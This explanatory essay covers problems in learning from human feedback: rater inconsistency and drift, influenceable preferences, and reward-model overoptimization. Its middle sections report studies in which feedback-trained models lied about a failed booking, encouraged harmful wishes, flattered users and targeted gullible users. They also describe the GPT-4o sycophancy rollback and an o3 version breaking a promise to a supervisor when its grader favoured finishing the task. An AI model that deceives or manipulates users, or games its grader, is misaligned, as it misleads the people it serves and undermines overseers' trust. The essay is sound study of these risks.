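Raters' preferences are harder to keep stable when they judge text. InstructGPT's contractors judged tasks ranging from brainstorming to story writing, and "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. If collection takes months, the developer may also rewrite the instructions, hire different raters or change the model that writes the responses. Events outside the project can also change which responses raters should prefer. A reply that recommends a program's newest version may be right in January and wrong in June because a newer version has come out.

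These are reasons to expect more drift with text, but they don't say how much there is.

### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test. Participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that used personal details about them and one that did not. A language model had selected questions for which the two replies differed substantially. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

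The last column of the table uses the formula above to calculate the fixed preference that would produce the same repeat rate if it were equally strong for every pair.

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Rate | Equivalent fixed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71:29 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85:15 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80:20 |

These rates are low for people judging replies to their own questions. Raters did not repeat about a quarter of their "much better" verdicts three days later. But a fixed 80:20 preference explains the overall figure just as well as a change of mind does. Some of the 24 mismatches may also not be reversals, because choosing the middle option, "about the same", the second time counted as a mismatch.

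The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but it isn't firmly established, at 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. The researchers still acted on the difference by dropping the slight preferences when they built and tested their reward model, which left 291 of 673 pairs.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got steadier answers to a different question when they asked eight people to rate how similar two chatbot responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs a second time, in reverse order and after at least 12 other items. Of the 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 matched the first rating exactly and the rest differed by one point. Ratings from two different people were within one point of each other only 78% of the time, so raters agreed with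 themselves more than with each other.

The contrast with the first study is smaller than it looks. A one-point change can turn "slightly better" into "about the same", which the first study would have counted as a mismatch. The second study also repeated questions within the same round of ratings, so people may have remembered their earlier answers. And it asked about similarity, which involves fewer considerations than preference.

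### How unstable people give a stable average

Suppose 1,000 raters each choose the first of two responses with probability 0.7. If they are all asked twice, about 42% will contradict themselves. But the share who choose the first response will fall between about 67% and 73% in 95% of such surveys. A reward model learns from this share, so individual raters can be inconsistent as long as the share stays stable.

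Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, report an average of this kind. They collected more than 18,000 judgments of chatbot replies that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They randomly split the conversations in half and used each half to estimate how much people liked each of four positions, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. For overall preference, the reliability of these estimates was 0.975 for labeled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabeled ones, where 1 is perfect.

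In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average of nine people's ratings had a reliability of 0.996. The individual raters already agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so averaging their ratings could add little reliability.

Neither result is evidence that preferences stay the same over time. The second measures agreement between people, and the first compares random halves of the answers, each with the same mixture of early and late ones. If everyone had changed their favourite position midway through the project, the reliability would still be high. Splitting the answers by date instead would reveal the change.

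### Answers with no settled preference behind them

A fixed preference probability assumes that the rater has a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that raters often don't. In a 1964 study, many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave answers that looked almost random, apparently because they had no opinion but answered anyway.

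Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so asking at a different moment or with different wording can produce a different answer. A measurement artifact comes from the measurement process itself, for example when the rater misunderstands the task. Their fourth category is the genuine preference, which may still be unsettled.

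They looked for all four in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They searched for cases where the same person had scored nearly identical material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Of the 136 cases they found, 44 were exact repeats, with the same prompt, reply and model. They sorted these 44 by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
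| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

A rater might find the neutral reply balanced one day and evasive another. This reading is plausible, but the researchers couldn't observe what the raters were thinking and relied heavily on the content being rated. A researcher who sees no reason to prefer one greeting to another will classify every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude.

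The 44 cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. In their main table, 20% of near-duplicates in PRISM are inconsistent, but the share is 55% in a robustness check with the same threshold for similar prompts. The second figure probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which may deserve different scores. An unstable score also doesn't always change which reply scores higher. A fall from 87 to 54 does so only if the other reply's score lies in between.

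In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The dataset has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used three pairs of prompts that they considered different only in wording.

| What both prompts ask about | Raters who moved more than 30 points | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
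| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Averaging works best in cases like the app prompts, where more than a fifth of the raters changed their ratings a lot, but in both directions, so the average barely changed. For the reactor prompts, a similar share changed their ratings a lot and the average fell by 15 points, a gap that asking more people would not remove. The gap may not be an error, though. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and only the first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, which a careful rater could reasonably consider worse.

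### What the 18.6% measures

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, not by repeated judgments. They had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's scores. Raters with a ratio above the median counted as inconsistent. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 separating harmful from harmless. Excluding the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

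This measure can make a careful rater look inconsistent. A rater who scores a mild privacy question 10 and a plan to stalk someone 95 has a high variance within the privacy theme, but may give the same scores next month. The appendix also reports that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

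The finding is good evidence that a five-person panel's verdict depends on who is on it, but weak evidence that nearly a fifth of harm labels come from people without real preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, as in many RLHF comparisons. They also accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. Stability remains in doubt for close calls and questions of value. Even there, pure non-attitudes do limited harm in comparisons, because random answers favour neither response. Answers that depend on the wording or the order of presentation are more dangerous, because the reward model can learn the pattern.

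### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who suspect that stressful working conditions bias raters, propose that judgments depend on the rater's state, meaning their mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions while they work. If $r(x,y \mid s)$ is the score that a rater in state $s$ would give response $y$, then

$$P_s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big), \qquad \bar P = \mathbb{E}_s[P_s],$$

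where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward model never sees the states, so it learns from the mixture $\bar P$. In the simplest case, a fraction $f$ of the answers come from strained raters, and strain shifts the preference probability from $p_0$ by an amount $\delta$. The mixture is then

$$\bar P = p_0 + f\delta.$$

Suppose rested raters are split evenly between two replies, but strained raters, who give a fifth of the answers, choose the more comforting reply 65% of the time. That reply then wins 53% of the time overall instead of 50%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.12. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training makes the comforting reply about 3.3 times as likely, relative to the other one, as it would be if all the raters were rested.

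If the fraction of strained raters stays the same, so does $\bar P$. The data then satisfy the stationarity assumption, but the model learns the preferences of a partly strained workforce. Drift appears only if the fraction changes. For example, if the fraction rises from zero to 40% during the project, the comforting reply's share rises from 50% to 56%.

No data yet confirm this hypothesis, and the values of $f$ and $\delta$ are illustrative. The published evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material, and much less of it covers people who compare chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters favour immediate and unconditional emotional validation, and that this preference grows as they see more distressing material. Testing this directly would require records of individual raters, which companies keep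 private.

The proposed pilot study would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tülu 3 to check whether automatic measures of validation work reliably and whether the versions differ most on prompts about distress or loneliness. It could show that preference training changed the model's emotional style, but not that tired or distressed people caused the change, because GPT-4o, rather than human raters, judged the newly generated comparisons used to train the model.

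### Giving old answers less weight

If preferences have drifted, a developer can let recent comparisons count for more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO in this way and call the result NS-DPO, for non-stationary DPO. They begin with a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the score of a response can depend on the time $t$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y,t) - r(x,y',t)\big).$$

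They don't try to reconstruct how the scores moved. NS-DPO fits only the present scores, at time $T$, and reduces the influence of each comparison according to its age:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_i w^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\big(g(y_i^{+}) - g(y_i^{-})\big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of comparison $i$, $g$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss, and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $w$ at 0.95, the newest comparisons get full weight and those from 50 steps earlier get about 8% of that. As $w$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

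With $w$ at 0.95, the weighting gives a hundred equally large batches only as much total weight as about 20 batches at full strength. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker. For a simplified class of models with a fixed limit on total drift, Son and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of reward that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in standard results without drift.

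All the drift in the NS-DPO experiments was simulated. In one experiment, survey answers shifted step by step from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Including the date of each comparison in the prompt made no meaningful difference. In other experiments, one reward model supplied the early labels and another the late ones, or the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. When the change was strong and recent, NS-DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points.

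These changes were far larger than most developers should expect from people. When the researchers switched reward models, ordinary DPO did about as well as NS-DPO until more than 70% of the preferences differed between the two. In the experiment with helpfulness and safety, they also chose $w$ using the known date of the change, which a developer facing real drift wouldn't have. The results show that the correction works when preferences change drastically, but they provide little evidence about whether an ordinary dataset needs it.

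NS-DPO also assumes that the latest preferences are the right ones. That makes sense if the world has changed and old answers are out of date. But if raters have become exhausted, their latest answers are the worst, and giving those answers more weight makes the problem worse. And if the developer has only moved from cooking questions to legal ones, NS-DPO gives less weight to good evidence about cooking.

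The simulations with two reward models resemble what happens in practice when a developer replaces one AI rater with another. In that case, the developer knows the date of the change and can easily have the new rater judge the old pairs again, so there is no need to guess at weights. An AI rater that stays the same does not drift, but it can still be inconsistent. Ai and colleagues tested eight language models as judges and found that swapping the order of the two replies produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the most consistent model.

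It makes sense to measure drift in human raters before correcting it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the items. In their example, five people give a total of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Those 500 repeats would show, to within a few percentage points, how often raters overall give the same answer twice.

To tell drift from noise, the developer would have to space some repeats a week apart and others several months apart. If agreement is equally low at both intervals, the raters are probably just noisy. If agreement keeps falling as the interval grows, or if the share of raters preferring one response moves steadily in one direction, their preferences are changing.

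## Raters whom the trained system can influence

A rater is stationary only if their preferences hold steady on their own and the system being trained doesn't change them. People's preferences often change for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. *HorizonBench* (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and estimated that 17.5% of life events changed their preferences. But if the system's own outputs can change a rater's preferences, training may reward the system for changing them.

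The simulated robots of 2017 had almost no way to influence their raters. Hopper's input contains no information about the rater, and its only outputs are joint torques, which it can't use to address anyone. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object did mislead people about what the picture showed, but it didn't change what they wanted a grasping robot to do.

People have to read a chat model's reply before they can judge it, and the reply can contain arguments, flattery or reassurance, or leave things out. A paid rater who compares two replies to a stranger's question usually reads them only once, but a user who presses thumbs-up asked the question, may act on the answer, and may come back the next day with different beliefs.

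### A decision process in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this case. Their dynamic-reward version adds a variable $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate what the system does: preferences, beliefs, emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the ordinary state $s$:

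$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The same action can now get different scores from the same person at different times, so a developer has to decide whose score counts.

The main example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his original state, Bob rates each exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each exposure at +100. If the system stops exposing him, he returns to his original state. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that there are three steps.

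| Whose judgment counts | Three exposures | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's moment-by-moment reactions over time accepts one bad score to get good ones later. It would break even over two steps, and its advantage keeps growing beyond three. A system that maximises Bob's final opinion should influence him even if there is only one step, because his earlier objection doesn't count towards the score.

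Most people would side with the original Bob, but the numbers in the table don't justify that choice. The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of a problem may not be enough to determine which influence is legitimate, so someone has to make that judgment.

### Eight objectives and what each one costs

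They compare eight ways to choose whose judgment counts. Each has a failure that shows up in simple examples.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Changing the person pays if they become easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Early preferences get locked in, even if the person later regrets them |
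| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave their preferences on their natural path | Doing nothing may be almost the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person at this step, ignoring all later ones | The system is less capable, and quick forms of influence still pay |
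| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the developer considers correct | Someone has to pick that version, and serving it can push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must find the system at least as good as its absence | If the versions disagree enough, only doing nothing qualifies |

A system that optimizes initial reward can still change people's preferences, even though it seems to have no reason to influence them when their later opinions don't count. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system serving his original ambition pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences as a side effect, and keeps him there even though each step is worth −10 by his new standards.

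Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that if influence raises the long-run average reward in these cases, a system maximising real-time reward will choose influence once it plans far enough ahead. But a short-sighted system has no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later.

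In the framework, RLHF is closest to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. If the response has changed a rater's mind, the rater chooses the winner with those changed views. The framework also lists language model RLHF under myopic reward, and one interpretation of reward modelling, learning the reward once and then optimising it, under initial reward. The same method therefore fits three of the eight rows, depending on which part of it is considered. The framework is useful for finding incentives to influence people, but toy examples can't show how strong those incentives are in a real training run.

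### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried such a training run. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on that feedback with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only single responses marked good or bad, then repeated the cycle with the updated model. Language models played all the users. There were about 128,000 starting situations of four kinds:

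| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Hearing nothing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
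| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

These problems differ, and only some involve changing the person. In the therapy and politics settings, the model told users what they already wanted to hear. In the booking setting, it gave them a false belief. The advice setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, comes closest to Bob's case, because the model changed what users did and their later ratings reflected the result.

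In one version of the therapy experiment, only a few users were "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others good advice. To see why, suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 per conversation, encouraging everyone earns −0.96, and treating the two groups differently earns 1. That is only 0.04 more than giving everyone good advice, but nothing in the feedback discourages it. The model could tell the groups apart because each conversation began with a description of the user. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer called the gameable users gullible.

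The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model learned to replace lying with subtler tactics, such as asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

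The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward it. It does show that a very small share of users might be enough to teach a model that behaviour. The experiment provides little evidence about slow manipulation, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make the model noticeably more harmful.

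### The GPT-4o update

Six months later, a failure of this kind affected real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

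The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI partly blames this signal. In its early assessment, several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so OpenAI thought it had probably amplified the shift.

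OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Offline tests looked good, but none of the release tests measured it. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

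OpenAI had the data, and its account is unflattering to the company. But OpenAI wrote it within a week of the rollback and reports no experiment that removed only the feedback signal, so how much the signal contributed to the problem is unknown. The account also isn't evidence that the model changed what people wanted, since users may have liked agreement all along.

Earlier the same week, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, for the same reason that planning ahead helps with clickbait. It less obviously helps with lasting influence, because a user whose preferences have changed may still be satisfied.

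### Evidence from real users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An automated system flagged conversations that could distort the user's picture of reality, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. The most common type of severe case, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

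In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the ones flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes scored the riskier response higher. So adding thumbs-ups to the reward could make these conversations more common, and a conventional reward model might not prevent it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out that the ratings may also reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

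They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what happened next. In one group of about 50 cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs, and many seemed to have acted on them, for instance by ending relationships. Most of these users expressed no regret. Like Bob after the influence, they would give the wrong answer if asked whether the chatbot had helped. In another group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted and often regretted it immediately.

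To test whether preferences change, researchers need to ask the same people twice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a study with OpenAI. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and whether they would choose a person; they could choose both.

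| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the content of the conversations shifted their stated preferences, at least by the end of the month. The study didn't measure whether the change lasted or whether people acted on it. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the final sample.

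The shift may also be ordinary learning. In the team's shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI for five minutes found it more supportive than they had expected, and trying something is usually a good reason to change your mind about it. The question was also about whom people would talk to, which is different from which of two responses they would prefer.

Still, users might well reward the behaviours most associated with the shift. People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose an AI afterwards, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation increase in validation. This is a correlation, and people who already leaned towards AI may have invited more validation. If users also gave such replies more thumbs-ups, training on their feedback would strengthen a behaviour that may make them prefer the system. The study didn't test that loop, and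 I know of no experiment that has tested it with real users. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that most metrics and modelling techniques for language models don't account for preferences that adapt.

### Why paid raters are harder to influence

Most of this concerns feedback from users. Standard RLHF uses paid raters instead, and several features of their work limit what a model can gain by influencing them.

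The model usually knows nothing about the rater. Williams and colleagues consider this the important difference, because a model that can't identify the gameable 2% can't treat them differently. In the example above, it would have to choose between an average reward of 0.96 for giving everyone good advice and −0.96 for encouraging everyone. Only tricks that work on the average rater would still increase its reward. Raters who chat with the model themselves, as they did for an early Anthropic assistant, are an exception because the conversation reveals something about them.

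Comparing two responses also gives some protection against their influence on the rater. If a charming response improves the rater's mood, and this adds the same amount to both scores, the effect cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The effect of a misleading argument that makes one response look correct doesn't cancel, because it raises only that response's score.

Once the comparisons have been collected, there is often no rater left to influence, because a fixed reward model or a fixed set of comparisons doesn't change in response to the system's outputs. Assuming that the system doesn't change the rater therefore seems fairly safe for one-off labelling by paid raters, but it is much less safe for a product that learns from its own users.

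### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

A model can aim at a rater's approval without knowing that particular rater. It may only need to have learned in training what graders tend to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this. In the study, a "grader" is whatever scores a model's output, including a reward model, and a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

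In one of the researchers' examples, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, and a prompt like that can also look like a test, so they didn't rely on such prompts for their measurements.

Instead, they changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader wanted one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. For the other copy they swapped the two. If $f$ is a behaviour, the measure is

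$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the other party wants } f.$$

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that sides with the grader, and negative for one that sides with the other party.

They applied this to o3 at several points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of breaking the promise:

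| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

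Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour also grew over the run for trivial choices of coding style. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, so later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

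The evidence is good for this one run, but it comes from short programming tasks, and training a model on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. It also concerns reinforcement learning in general. The documents described automatic graders that score code, and nobody in the experiment compared two responses. The study doesn't show that a model can manipulate a human rater, or that training on human comparisons makes models reward-seeking.

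A program that computes a checkable reward, for example by running tests, has no opinions to change, but a model can still learn to aim for a high score instead of the developer's purpose. As long as the program rewards what the developer wants, the two aims produce the same behaviour, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one the model has learned.

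## Collecting new comparisons while the system learns

A policy can exploit a reward model without having any beliefs about graders, because training reinforces whatever scores highest. If the reward model mistakenly overrates some behaviour, the policy tends to learn it. Such mistakes are most likely for behaviour unlike anything the raters have compared. The 2017 method guarded against this by collecting new comparisons throughout training. Language model developers often weakened this safeguard, partly because it was awkward to run.

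### What the early answers leave out

An untrained Hopper mostly falls over. Comparisons of its first clips can train a reward model to score standing above falling, but not to rank two running styles, because the robot can't run yet. Once it can, the reward model's scores for different running styles are guesses, because it was trained on clips without any running.

Christiano and colleagues therefore asked raters questions throughout the run, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far. Raters answered about as many questions between steps one million and two million as between ten million and twenty million. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward model early on and still let the reward model adapt later.

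They also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start, using 700 synthetic answers per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. The endless Pong rallies came from policies that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, probably because a beginner loses most points and early clips therefore show few points being won. The synthetic rater never made a mistake, so rater error can't explain the failure.

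Choosing questions by disagreement between reward models sometimes did worse than choosing at random, perhaps because disagreement doesn't show whether the answer will matter. Suppose three reward models predict that the first clip wins with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their predictions differ, so the method sends the pair to the rater. If all three predict 0.5, the pair looks like a close call and the method skips it. That is sensible, but the predictions may differ over an odd stumble that the policy will never repeat. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the result, but left that to future work.

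### Online and offline collection in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues tested the same safeguard on text. In the offline version, raters compared only the original model's responses. In the online version, they also judged the current policy's responses, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Both versions used the same number of rater judgments. Raters then compared the resulting models on 1,024 prompts per task. Three raters judged each prompt, and the majority decided.

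| Task | Answers used in training | Online model preferred | Offline model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid descriptions | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for the Reddit summaries, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The 64% figure is the better one to use because it comes from the results table, which describes how they measured it.

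Training runs vary, so the gain on summaries is less certain than it would seem from 1,024 prompts. In the same table, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 answers lost 40:60 to one trained on 30,000. Still, online collection did better than offline on both datasets, and the researchers noticed that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate. They suggest that the style tasks showed no difference because those tasks need so little data.

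Despite this result, the team decided to collect answers in batches in future. They gave three practical reasons:

1. Data collection, reward model training and reinforcement learning all ran together, so a bug in any of them broke the whole process.
2. It was hard to improve one part at a time. Often the only way to debug an online run was to switch briefly to offline training.
3. Quality control was too slow. By the time the system identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

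The third problem got worse as the policy improved. The contractor checked workers with hidden test questions built from the original model's text, and as the policy's style changed, these became easier to tell apart from real questions. In an earlier version, where raters scored responses from 1 to 10, the scores also drifted as raters got used to the new responses. Collecting new judgments can therefore itself make raters less consistent over time, although this should affect comparisons less than scores.

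Retraining between batches of comparisons keeps the safeguard but makes it slower, and collecting only one batch removes it. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations collect preference data once, from fixed policies. The paper cites published research methods, so its claim is weak evidence about what the leading companies do.

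### How far a policy can go against a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when the comparisons stop but training continues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

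The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. The second is for reinforcement learning. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method, and $\beta$ here is not the strength of the KL penalty.

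With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in the second formula, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7. The gain falls to zero at a divergence of about 55, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to two kinds of error. The first is independent noise in the reward model's score. If this noise has the same variance as true quality, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. Selecting for high scores then raises quality by less than it raises the score, but doesn't lower it. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to the second kind of error, which appears when the policy leaves the range of the training data. For instance, a bias towards length does more damage once answers are longer than any the raters compared.

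New comparisons should help mainly with the second kind. Suppose a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

In the example, four rounds would raise the gain at a divergence of 55 from zero to about 5.1. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when rounds become very short. Their experiments also leave out rater error, since the gold model is right by definition.

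These experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same problem in newer ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the number of comparisons $M$ to the picture. In their model, the best possible gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.01, then with 60,000 comparisons a divergence above about 7 can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the threshold to about 9.4 and the limit itself from 3.8 to 4.3 standard deviations.

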